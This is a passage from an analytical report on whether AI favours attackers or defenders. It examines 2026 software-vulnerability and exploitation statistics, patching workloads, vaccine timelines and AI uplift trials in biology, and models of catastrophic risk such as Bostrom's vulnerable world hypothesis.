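The share has been stable only within 2026. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, traced it from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 down to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, when VulnCheck listed 495 exploited flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such data, shows about 36,000 new flaws for the same six months. Subtracting these mid-year totals from the November ones gives a rough picture of what happened next:

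| Period | New flaws per month | Newly exploited flaws per month | Exploited as a share of new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,000 | 74 | 1.8% |
| January to June 2026 | 6,000 | 83 | 1.4% |
| July to mid-November 2026 | 14,400 | 194 | 1.4% |

In the first half of the year, new flaws rose by 45% over the previous six months, while exploited flaws rose by only 10%. Garrity concluded that people had overhyped the danger of AI-assisted flaw-finding, and that better models would probably help defenders more than attackers for now. But after June, the monthly number of newly exploited flaws more than doubled, if VulnCheck counted the same way throughout.

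Much of that increase may have come in the autumn. Zero Day Clock, which merges several catalogs including VulnCheck's, listed only 674 exploited flaws by the end of August. If its count is comparable with VulnCheck's, about half of the year's exploited flaws date from the next eleven weeks, which fits the NCSC's account.

Other sources differ on the size and timing of the increase. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, October 1, 2026) reported Google's finding that the number of exploitations had almost doubled.

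### What counts as exploited

VulnCheck lists a flaw as exploited when it first finds evidence that someone has used it. The evidence may come from a company that investigated a break-in or from a decoy, a vulnerable machine that researchers put online to see who attacks it. A flaw can therefore be listed without having caused anyone a loss.

Stricter definitions of exploitation give smaller numbers. CISA's list of exploited flaws grew by only 245 in 2025, compared with 884 for VulnCheck's. CISA's count would be about 0.5% of the year's new flaws. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) also puts the exploited share well under 1%.

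VulnCheck's 1.4% divides a mixture of old and new flaws by the number of new ones, so it isn't the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw, either. VulnCheck listed 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, and 148 of them were already more than a year old (*State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026). Of the flaws published in 2025, attackers had exploited about 1% by the end of that year (VulnCheck, 2026).

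Delays can also make the share fall even if attackers behave the same. Suppose attackers always exploit 2% of flaws, a year after publication. Researchers publish 50,000 flaws in the first year and 100,000 in the second. In the second year, attackers exploit 1,000 flaws from the first, which is only 1% of the flaws published that year. The share returns to 2% only if publication stops growing. Since new flaws more than doubled in 2026, their final exploited share could be well above 1.4%.

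Giving every group of flaws the same amount of time avoids this problem. Garrity counted the flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication and found about 200 for the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Early exploitation was therefore flat in the first half of 2026, even though many more flaws were available. A similar count for flaws published since September would show whether that has changed.

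Attackers did get faster at exploiting published flaws. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that were zero-days, meaning attackers had used them by the day of publication, fell from 29% to 23%.

### A thousand attacks and eight flaws

In November 2026, researchers published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, free software that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use to keep patient records. VulnCheck published many of them, starting on November 8, and set up decoys running the software in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attacks came the next day. Intruders stole database passwords and installed programs that would let them back in.

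Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses, using eight different flaws. The campaign adds at most eight to the count in VulnCheck's catalog and nothing to the count in CISA's, which had listed none of those flaws. More attacks using the same eight flaws would not have changed either count.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can't measure their power relative to defenders, because it can stay stable while the number of break-ins changes. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 flaws in one year, and attackers exploit 14 of them to break into 100 hospitals. The next year, researchers publish 2,000 flaws and attackers exploit 28, so the share is still 1.4%. Attackers might break into only 50 hospitals that year because hospitals patch faster, or into 1,000 because AI agents try every flaw on every hospital.

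The number of published flaws mostly reflects how hard people search for flaws and how willing they are to report them, so it is weak support for the view that AI leaves the balance unchanged and raises the stakes. People understandably read the figures that way because they resemble the missile contest, in which the same share of missiles got through while the number of hits rose. But each missile was an attempt to hit a ship, and most published flaws are not attempted attacks.

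Trend Micro cites an analysis in which the share of new security flaws rated critical fell from about 13% in 2024 to 7% in 2025. With roughly 40,000 new flaws in the first year and 48,000 in the second, the number of critical ones would have fallen from about 5,200 to 3,400 even though the total grew. If AI tools find thousands of minor flaws that no attacker wants, the share that attackers exploit will drop without making anyone safer.

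To measure relative power, researchers would need to know how many times attackers tried to break into comparable organizations and how often they succeeded. Decoys can help count attempts but not successes, since nobody defends them. They also miss many of the flaws attackers use. Zero Day Clock notes that one large decoy network has detected attacks on only a quarter of the flaws listed as exploited, including 45% of those in network devices but 2% of those in operating systems.

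### The work of patching

The increase in defenders' work is easier to establish. Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday May 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly release covered 137 flaws, in addition to 133 browser flaws the company had patched that month. In October, Microsoft fixed over 1,400, Krebs on Security reported, which is five to ten times as many as in May, depending on whether the October figure includes browsers. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in the same month.

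The work of installing fixes hasn't necessarily grown tenfold, because software makers bundle them. Wilson (2026), in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*, mentions single updates with up to 1,000 fixes and argues that the number is misleading because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. A hospital may need about ten hours to test and install an update whether it contains 100 fixes or 1,000. But a bigger update changes more code, so more can go wrong, and the hospital has less time to look for problems if attackers are already studying the patch.

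Defenders have started to focus on the most dangerous flaws. In June 2026, CISA told US federal agencies to set patching deadlines based on whether a machine is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether intruders have already got in. Companies take a median of 43 days to fix critical bugs, so few could meet that deadline without changing how they work.

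Since October 26, the curl project has taken reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more people can help assess and fix them, and kept only serious ones private. According to Cornelißen, more than 90% of the reports it had received in recent years were of low or medium severity. The change saves maintainers time but lets attackers read about these flaws before a fix exists.

Rushed patching can also cause the kind of disruption it is supposed to prevent. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's services and several US agencies, including the National Security Agency. Officials blamed most of them on technical problems, though the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident. The Associated Press reported that the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching of flaws that AI had found. If so, the agency lost working time guarding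 against an attack that never came. Such losses count toward *D*, the defenders' costs, which can grow even when no attack succeeds.

### What has it cost?

Counts of flaws and patches don't measure losses in dollars. The FBI publishes a yearly total of the losses that victims report to it, so the total for 2026 won't appear until 2027. Even then, it will be an imperfect measure of what cyberattacks cost, because it includes investment scams and other frauds that don't involve breaking into a computer, and because many victims never report their losses.

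Ransom payments measure what attackers earn, which can fall while victims' losses rise. Suppose gangs break into 10 hospitals one year and eight pay $1 million each. The next year, the gangs break into 20, but only four pay because more hospitals have good backups. Ransoms fall from $8 million to $4 million, but twice as many hospitals have to close wards and rebuild their systems.

Security spending can also rise or fall for several reasons. A hospital might spend more because attacks are worse, because it has bought more computers, or because AI has made protection a better investment. It might spend less because AI provides the same protection for less money. To tell whether the contest has become more expensive, we would need the combined costs, including the attackers' costs and the victims' unpaid downtime, and nobody collects all of that data.

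### Other explanations for the rise

More thorough record-keeping explains part of the growth in published flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points to organizations clearing backlogs, more security notices on GitHub, and the growing amount of software. More organizations can also now issue CVE numbers for their own products. Linux, for example, gained that right in 2024 and began numbering thousands of routine bug fixes (Epoch AI, 2026). Partly for this reason, Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones.

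Still, those changes began before 2026, and AI probably accounts for most of the sudden jump. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck also attributes most of it to AI. Anthropic's program contributed a small part, with 442 CVE entries by November 9, or about 0.5% of the year's total. The rest of the AI-driven increase came from many researchers and companies searching code with AI.

Better detection could also inflate the count of exploited flaws. VulnCheck began adding flaws from its decoys in October 2025, and it was the first to report 37 of the 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The increase over the previous half-year was only about 45, so the decoys might account for much of it. They are a weaker explanation for the later jump, unless VulnCheck greatly expanded them over the summer.

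Attackers also have more kinds of software to attack. The number of exploited flaws in web publishing tools and plugins rose from about six a month in 2021 to 26 a month in 2026, while the number in operating systems barely changed. VulnCheck found 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, including tools for building models and running agents. Some of the rise comes from organizations adopting new software, including AI, and would have happened even if attackers' tools had stayed the same.

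Cybercrime was growing before these models arrived, though sources disagree about how fast. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) found that attackers exploited 146 newly published, high-severity flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Zero Day Clock's broader count rose from 479 in 2021 to 868 in 2024, about 22% a year, then fell to 852 in 2025. If VulnCheck's 2025 count of 884 had grown by 22% in 2026, it would have reached about 1,080 by the end of December. The actual count was over 1,360 by mid-November, so earlier growth alone doesn't explain the increase in 2026.

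Cheap models best explain the timing of the rise in AI-assisted attacks. Selected defenders had Mythos from April, and the NCSC dates the rise from September. The attackers it described were using open models and standalone hacking tools, often against weaknesses that a skilled person could have found years ago. The change for them was mainly the lower cost of searching for weaknesses. If that is right, attacks depend less on how capable the best model is than on how soon a good enough one becomes cheap, and early access gives defenders the months before that happens.

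## Can biological defense advance as fast as biological attack?

A software company can write a patch once and send it to every customer the same night. Defenders against a pathogen have to design a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it, while the pathogen replicates on its own. AI could therefore improve attackers' and defenders' knowledge of biology by the same factor and still leave people less protected than before.

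### Two days of design

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. Two days later, Moderna had settled on the design of its vaccine. US regulators authorized it on December 18, 342 days after the genome was published.

Trials took up most of the time in between. In the final trial, about 30,000 volunteers received two injections of vaccine or placebo four weeks apart. Researchers then had to wait until enough volunteers had caught COVID-19 to compare the two groups. Manufacturing and delivery took longer still. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

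An AI that designed vaccines ten times faster would have saved Moderna less than two days. Waiting also held up the hospital's patches, but it costs more in an epidemic because infections multiply. If infections double every *T* days, an outbreak that starts with *N* infections has

*N* × 2ᵗᐟᵀ

after *t* days, until it begins to run out of people to infect. With ten infections at the start and a doubling time of one week, there are about 200,000 after 100 days. A vaccine that arrived a week earlier would face half as many.

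AI can't speed up all of the attackers' work either, because some of it is physical, but a delay in preparation only postpones their attack. A defender who needs four more weeks during the outbreak faces 16 times as many infections.

### The 100-day target

In 2021, the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics, estimates in *100 Days Mission* that this speed could have prevented nearly 800 million COVID-19 infections in lower-middle-income countries alone by the end of 2021.

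The world isn't ready to meet the 100-day target. Research funding has fallen sharply since 2022. In January 2026, IPPS, the secretariat that tracks progress toward the target, called preparedness "increasingly fragile" (*Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow*, 2026). Health Policy Watch reported that the secretariat believes many regions can't meet the target.

A real test came a few months later, when an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of Congo. It was caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine. The table compares the response with Moderna's work in 2020. The 2026 figures marked "about" are day counts between published dates.

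| | Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, 2020 | Bundibugyo vaccines, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | genome published | first case reported |
| First volunteer vaccinated | day 65 | day 80 |
| Trial of effectiveness begins | day 198 | about day 175 (existing Ebola vaccine), about day 210 (new vaccine) |
| First authorization | day 342 | none by about day 210 |

Institutions reacted much faster to the Bundibugyo emergency than to earlier Ebola outbreaks. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, note that the international emergency declaration came 12 days after the first reports, compared with 138 days in West Africa in 2014. CEPI signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks.

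Even so, the main trial began only on October 26, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). It started with a vaccine licensed against a related virus. The trial added the first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo itself on November 30, by which time the country had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths (CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026)).

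AI improved enormously between 2020 and 2026, but the steps in the table took about as long as before. The comparison is rough because COVID-19 vaccine makers had vast budgets and years of research on related coronaviruses, and trials are much harder to run in eastern Congo than in the United States. AI may also have helped in ways that these dates don't show, but there is no sign yet that it has removed the slow steps.

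### The case for attack and the case against

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have a strong advantage in biology. Treatments take a long time to develop, and many viruses still have no cure. A small release can also grow into a worldwide disaster because the pathogen copies itself. The paper concludes that governments and companies should restrict access to AI that can engineer such weapons.

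Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those results don't show that the models would help.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the attack as an example of what a small group can do, and argue that a similar group with AI could do far worse.

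But Aum Shinrikyo is also evidence for the other side. Sarin is a chemical and doesn't copy itself. The cult had also tried biological attacks, but they caused no known deaths despite its money and trained scientists. An attacker has to succeed at several tasks, from making an agent to spreading it effectively, and failure at any of them ruins the plan.

If a group must complete four such jobs and has a 50% chance at each, its overall chance of success is about 6%. If AI raises the chance to 90% at the two jobs that depend mostly on knowledge, the overall chance rises to 20%. The group is then about three times as likely to succeed, but it will still probably fail, because AI didn't improve its chances at the two jobs that depend on skill and equipment.

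Few people want to start a pandemic. A contagious disease can spread to the attacker's own side and kill people there, as the invented country of Stateground feared. That deters most governments, but not someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. Such people have rarely had the necessary skills, so much of the danger depends on whether AI can provide them.

### Can AI teach a beginner to work in a laboratory?

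AI models were passing written tests in biology by early 2025. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. However, written tests don't measure the ability to carry out experiments.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps novices with biology tasks. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them all internet access. They also gave a randomly chosen half access to leading AI models. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus.

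Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which means AI may have lowered the success rate by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had an effect somewhere in between. People with AI tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

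*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares this trial with others, including these:

| Type of task | Year | Participants | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| written | 2024 | 100 | at most a mild benefit, not statistically significant |
| laboratory | 2025 | 8 | no evidence of a benefit |
| laboratory | 2025 | 10 | AI group did better, but the study was too small to be sure |
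| computer | 2026 | 57 | novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate |
| laboratory | 2026 | 153 | no significant difference in completion |

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) infers from such results that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The studies used different models and tasks, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the laboratory work itself.

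*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) makes the laboratory result less reassuring. It reanalyzes the AI group's conversations and notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial. In one task, 56 of the 60 people who got started seemed to have chosen suitable materials, but only 12 succeeded, which made poor lab technique look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked. If those 29 are the right group to count, 41% succeeded at the hands-on stage.

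The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes, and they expect that trials with newer models could show a larger benefit. But the 29 may have been the most able participants, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice.

Lacking some practical skills will hold attackers back longer than lacking others. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that a beginner can learn basic laboratory techniques in weeks, so attackers' inexperience gives defenders little protection. They consider expert judgment a real barrier because developing it often takes years of practice and a mentor.

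Automation could lower the barrier further. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. But people built the laboratory, kept it supplied and fixed some of its failures. Its creators also didn't test whether novices could use it for dangerous work.

Defenders get help from the same models, and they already have the training and equipment to act on good advice. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made a routine laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient (*Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab*, 2025). That gain might not bring a vaccine any sooner, so a fair comparison with the novice trials would have to measure how much AI speeds up the whole process of protecting people.

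### A patch for DNA orders

Many of the companies that make DNA for scientists use software to check orders for dangerous material. A Microsoft-led study by Wittmann and colleagues, published in *Science* in October 2025, tested four of these programs on tens of thousands of potentially harmful AI-generated protein designs.

Two of the programs did fairly well, one had mixed results, and one missed most of the designs. Before publishing, the researchers told the software's makers about the problem, and three of the four programs received updates. Afterward, the programs caught an average of about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

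In this round of move and countermove, defenders caught up within months because their countermove was software and didn't need a clinical trial. The researchers also treated the weakness much as security researchers treat a zero-day, and arranged for a separate organization to control access to the sensitive details.

The test ran entirely on computers and nobody made the proteins, so it's unknown how many of the 3% that got through would work as weapons. The study also didn't test the updated software against attackers who had adapted to it. The updates protect people only if DNA suppliers install them and check their orders, which many governments don't require.

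### Putting AI to work on defense

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026. A month later it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives selected developers free access to the model for defensive work. The first partners include a company that screens DNA orders, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI also gave access to CEPI for its vaccine work, including on the Ebola outbreak, and to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is studying how the model could help it choose candidate treatments.

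These partners could gain time at the start of an outbreak, when it matters most. If infections were doubling every week and AI helped a health agency recognize a new disease three weeks earlier, the agency would face an eighth as many infections. But OpenAI's announcement describes plans and partners, and includes no measure of how much faster anyone has worked.

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing, clinics and trust. Better models don't directly supply any of these.

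The company Red Queen Bio wants biological defenses to grow as fast as AI capabilities. It plans to use AI models and automated laboratories to map the threats that AI could make possible and build medical countermeasures before anyone needs them. It raised $15 million in a first funding round led by OpenAI, according to TechInformed.

Preparing countermeasures before an outbreak is a good way to speed up the response. The Bundibugyo response took 80 days to vaccinate its first volunteer, and a vaccine that had already passed early safety tests could have saved much of that time. But the company has to guess which threats to prepare for, and each countermeasure may work against only one of them. It also has to pay for trials and factories, and $15 million is very little for that.

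### Defenses that work against any germ

One of Garfinkel and Dafoe's four conditions for defenders to benefit as both sides increase their effort is that defenders can fully cover every route of attack. If each possible pathogen counts as a route, vaccines can't meet this condition, because the list of possible pathogens has no clear end and a vaccine against one may do nothing against the next.

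Germs can enter the body by only a few routes, and the air is the hardest to avoid. A filter or a respirator (a mask that seals against the face) doesn't have to be designed for a particular germ to catch it, so one device can work against germs that nobody has seen before. It also works on the first day of an outbreak, if people already have it.

The other three conditions also fit, with some complications. A well-fitted respirator strongly protects one person against one route of infection. An attacker can still exploit gaps, such as homes and restaurants where people take their masks off, and a single success can start an outbreak. But the defense doesn't have to stop every infection, as long as each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average.

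Suppose each person would normally infect three others. Cleaner air halves that number and respirators halve it again, which leaves 0.75, so the outbreak shrinks. If these measures cover only half of the encounters in which people could infect each other, the average is

3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 1.9,

and the outbreak keeps growing. Unlike the leaky vaccines that farmers give to chickens, these measures reduce spread itself, so they also protect people who don't use them.

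School trials suggest that disinfecting indoor air protects people less when it leaves gaps. During a measles epidemic in 1941, W. F. Wells and colleagues compared Philadelphia-area classrooms with and without ultraviolet lamps that disinfected the air. About 13% of susceptible children caught measles in the classrooms with lamps, compared with about 54% in the others. Later trials elsewhere found little or no benefit, probably because the children also infected one another outside class, for example on school buses.

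More recent evidence is also mixed. During COVID-19, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found 39% fewer cases in Georgia elementary schools that had improved their ventilation than in those that hadn't. Schools weren't assigned the improvements at random, so other differences could explain part of the gap. In a large randomized trial in Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues raised proper mask-wearing in villages from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. The trial used cloth and surgical masks, which leak around the edges, and most people still weren't wearing them properly.

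Respirators filter much better. The common N95 type must stop at least 95% of test particles, though it protects less if it fits badly. Reusable rubber respirators last for years in storage. At an assumed $30 each, giving one to each of 50 million people who keep hospitals, power and food supplies running would cost $1.5 billion, before spare filters, storage and training. That is a hundred times what Red Queen Bio raised, but far less than the trillions of dollars COVID-19 cost.

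Cleaning the air everywhere costs more, because every building needs its own equipment and upkeep. Putting a $300 portable filter in each room of a 30-classroom school would cost $9,000, plus electricity and replacement filters, and the children would still go home to unfiltered air. However, the filters also help against colds and flu every winter, so a school can benefit even if no attack ever happens.

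Neither defense covers germs that spread through food, water or insects, and neither protects crops or livestock. Respirators also depend on someone noticing the outbreak in time to tell people to put them on. A disease that spreads for weeks before anyone falls seriously ill could infect many people before they start wearing respirators.

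## Can catastrophe become more likely while the odds of each attack stay the same?

Even if defenders stopped 999 out of 1,000 biological attacks, the one that got through could start a pandemic. The last of the four claims about AI is that such a catastrophe becomes more likely even if each attack is no more likely to succeed. That could happen because people make more attempts, successful attacks do more damage, or many defenders fail at the same time. A catastrophe could also happen by accident.

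### Rare successes and many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if *p* = 0.1% | Chance of at least one success if *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

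As with the missiles, each attempt's odds of success can stay the same while the number of successes grows. But some defenses lower the odds of every attempt. If a patch to widely used software cuts *p* from 0.1% to 0.01%, 1,000 attempts are only as dangerous as 100 were before.

The patch has to reach nearly everyone, because attackers look for whoever doesn't have it. Similarly, a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* illustrates this with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. France didn't extend the line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany's invasion plan took advantage of the gap.

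The formula counts only attempts that could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down a country's hospitals, so even a thousand attempts to steal a clinic's records wouldn't change the result. The recent rise in AI-assisted hacking is evidence of more attempts at ordinary crime. Attempts at mass killing are too rare to show a trend, so the claim that AI will multiply them is still an assumption.

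The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. Suppose a particular attack either can't work at all or works 0.2% of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 43% rather than the 63% the formula gives, because there is a 50% chance that the attack can never work. Later attempts are also more likely to succeed if attackers learn why earlier ones failed, and less likely to succeed if the earlier ones alerted defenders.

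### Losses that growth can't make up

The expected loss also rises when a successful attack does more damage, even if the odds of success stay the same. If a gang has a 10% chance of shutting down a hospital, at a cost of $10 million, the expected loss is $1 million. If the attack would now shut down 50 hospitals that share a scheduling system, at the same cost per hospital, a 10% chance of success means an expected loss of $50 million.

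*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but allow eventual recovery, such as the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's people. It uses "existential" for disasters from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including extinction. Survivors of a catastrophe can rebuild and work out what went wrong, but extinction leaves no one to do either.

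Economic growth can make up for a recoverable loss. An economy that grows by 2% a year becomes about seven times as large in a century. If it loses half its wealth once during that time, it still ends up more than three times as large as it began.

Now suppose the economy faces a 1% chance each year of ending for good. Its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Faster growth would make a surviving economy richer but wouldn't change its chance of surviving. The economy's average size can hide this risk, because it still grows to about 2.7 times the original size even when the cases where the economy has ended count as zero. In the simulations of hosts and parasites, a population crash could likewise eliminate a rare type for good, even if the population later recovered.

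One reply is that wealth and the capacity to recover grow along with the danger. If the worst cyberattack does ten times as much damage in an economy ten times as large, the damage is the same share of what people have. Richer societies can also afford more backups, spare equipment and stored food, so they might recover from losses that would once have been permanent. But societies can become harder to repair as they grow richer, for example if hospital staff forget how to work without computers. The reply therefore holds only if recovery improves at least as fast as the worst loss grows, which is as much an assumption as the original warning.

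### Does a larger risk make leaders more careful?

Some inventions make the results of war more extreme without changing which side has the advantage. For example, if armies can move faster and farther, total victory and total defeat can both become more likely, and stalemate less likely. Fearon expects such changes to help attackers too in practice, but that is a separate effect. If, as he argued, rulers avoid wars that could cost them their thrones, the greater danger could also make war less likely.

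Fearon illustrates the argument with two states that share a region. Each state values its territory at the square root of its share of the region, so losing its last piece of land hurts more than gaining a piece of the same size would help. Suppose a war ends in total victory, total defeat or an even split, with equal chances. The value of fighting is then

(1 + 0 + √0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.57.

Keeping about 32% of the region in peace has the same value. If the even split is no longer possible and each state has a 50% chance of winning everything, the average result of a war is still half the region. But the value of fighting falls to 0.5, so each state would now accept as little as 25% of the region in peace. Both states therefore prefer a wider range of peaceful agreements to war, even though neither has gained an advantage over the other.

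History offers some support. In data compiled by the political scientist Jack Levy, Fearon counts 20 wars with great powers on both sides from 1648 to 1789, or about one every seven years. From 1815 to 1913, when wars were more decisive, he counts four, or about one every 25 years. But great powers had been fighting each other less and less often since 1495, long before the mass armies that Fearon thinks made war riskier for rulers, so something else may explain much of the decline.

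The wars that did happen became deadlier. The five great-power wars of the 20th century killed an average of 4.3 million soldiers each, or about 21 million in all, more than four times the total for all 32 wars that involved a great power between 1648 and 1789. Caution may make wars rarer without reducing total deaths.

Fear of being attacked first can also push leaders to start a war. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which both superpowers could easily track each other's missile submarines and neither could detect a launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first would destroy the other and survive relatively unscathed, so each would have a strong reason to strike before its rival did.

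This imaginary case fits the view that equal gains raise the stakes better than most real cases do. Both sides gain the same ability to track submarines, and neither is more likely than the other to win, but a war that kills hundreds of millions of people becomes more likely. Fearon's argument relies on a cautious leader preferring peace to a gamble, so it stops working in Bostrom's case, where waiting is also a gamble.

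### Nuclear weapons made from glass and metal

Fearon's rulers could lose their thrones, but Bostrom uses a thought experiment to consider what would happen if people with nothing to lose could build nuclear weapons.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb required only a battery and a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

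Szilard might have tried to keep the method secret, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A US government ban on nuclear physics would have made people curious, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Bostrom argues that extortionists, people seeking revenge and people acting out of curiosity would eventually have destroyed many cities.

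The argument depends on the size of the population. If 1% of the world's eight billion people could build such a bomb and one in a million of those wanted to use it, about 80 people would try. The result would be a disaster even if nearly everyone were peaceful. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilization even if they would lose a great deal themselves.

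Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless societies become far better at preventing destructive acts and at cooperating globally. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

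A weapon that does more damage can threaten civilization even if it is harder to make. Suppose it takes five people with some skill a year to build a small nuclear bomb. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive, because few groups would succeed and each would destroy only part of a city. But if the same five people could spend the year making a germ that would kill billions after a single release, one successful group would be enough, and Bostrom expects civilization would probably last only a few years.

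Deterrence does little in either case. It fails against people with nothing to lose, and it gets weaker as the number of suspects grows, because attackers can foresee that they will be harder to identify. Suppose investigators find evidence that rules out 99 of every 100 innocent suspects. If only nine governments could have carried out the attack, that evidence will probably identify the culprit. With 9,000 capable groups, about 90 innocent ones would remain under suspicion, and a victim who retaliated would probably punish the wrong people.

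Under the hypothesis, equal gains could also be disastrous if they arrive at different times. A vulnerability, in Bostrom's terms, opens when someone discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction and closes when people can afford protection against it. If attackers gain from AI ten years before defenders gain the same amount, the catastrophe could happen during those ten years.

Some people do have the motive this argument assumes, since Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. But nobody has found a weapon that is both as destructive and as easy to make as the ones Bostrom imagines. The laboratory trials of AI and novices tested a much smaller step than making such a weapon, and the largest found no significant difference in how many people finished the core tasks with and without AI. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody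 should confidently reject it.

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was skeptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too heavily on governance to prevent it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, objected that this image makes disaster look inevitable, as if anyone who keeps drawing must eventually pull out a black ball, but acknowledged that Bostrom doesn't claim this.

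The arithmetic supports the commenter. Repeated risk leads to certain disaster only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If civilization faces a 1% chance of destruction every decade forever, its eventual destruction is certain. But if the chance is 1% this decade and halves every decade after that, the total chance over all of time is just under 2%.

### When everyone fails at once

On June 12, 2025, one faulty change brought down Google's cloud services around the world (Google's incident report, quoted in Willison, 2025). The change contained unintended blank fields, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. In each region, the software that checks customers' usage limits read the blank fields and crashed repeatedly. Having separate regions didn't help, because they all ran the same code on the same data.

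Shared systems can make a disaster more likely without changing any single user's odds. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance of closing for a week in a given year. If the closures are independent, about ten hospitals close in a typical year, and more than 30 closures in a year is extremely unlikely. When one hospital closes, ambulances can go to another.

If all 1,000 hospitals depend on one supplier that has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, each hospital still has a 1% chance of closing that year, and the long-run average is still ten closures a year. But about once a century, all the hospitals close together and ambulances have nowhere to take patients.

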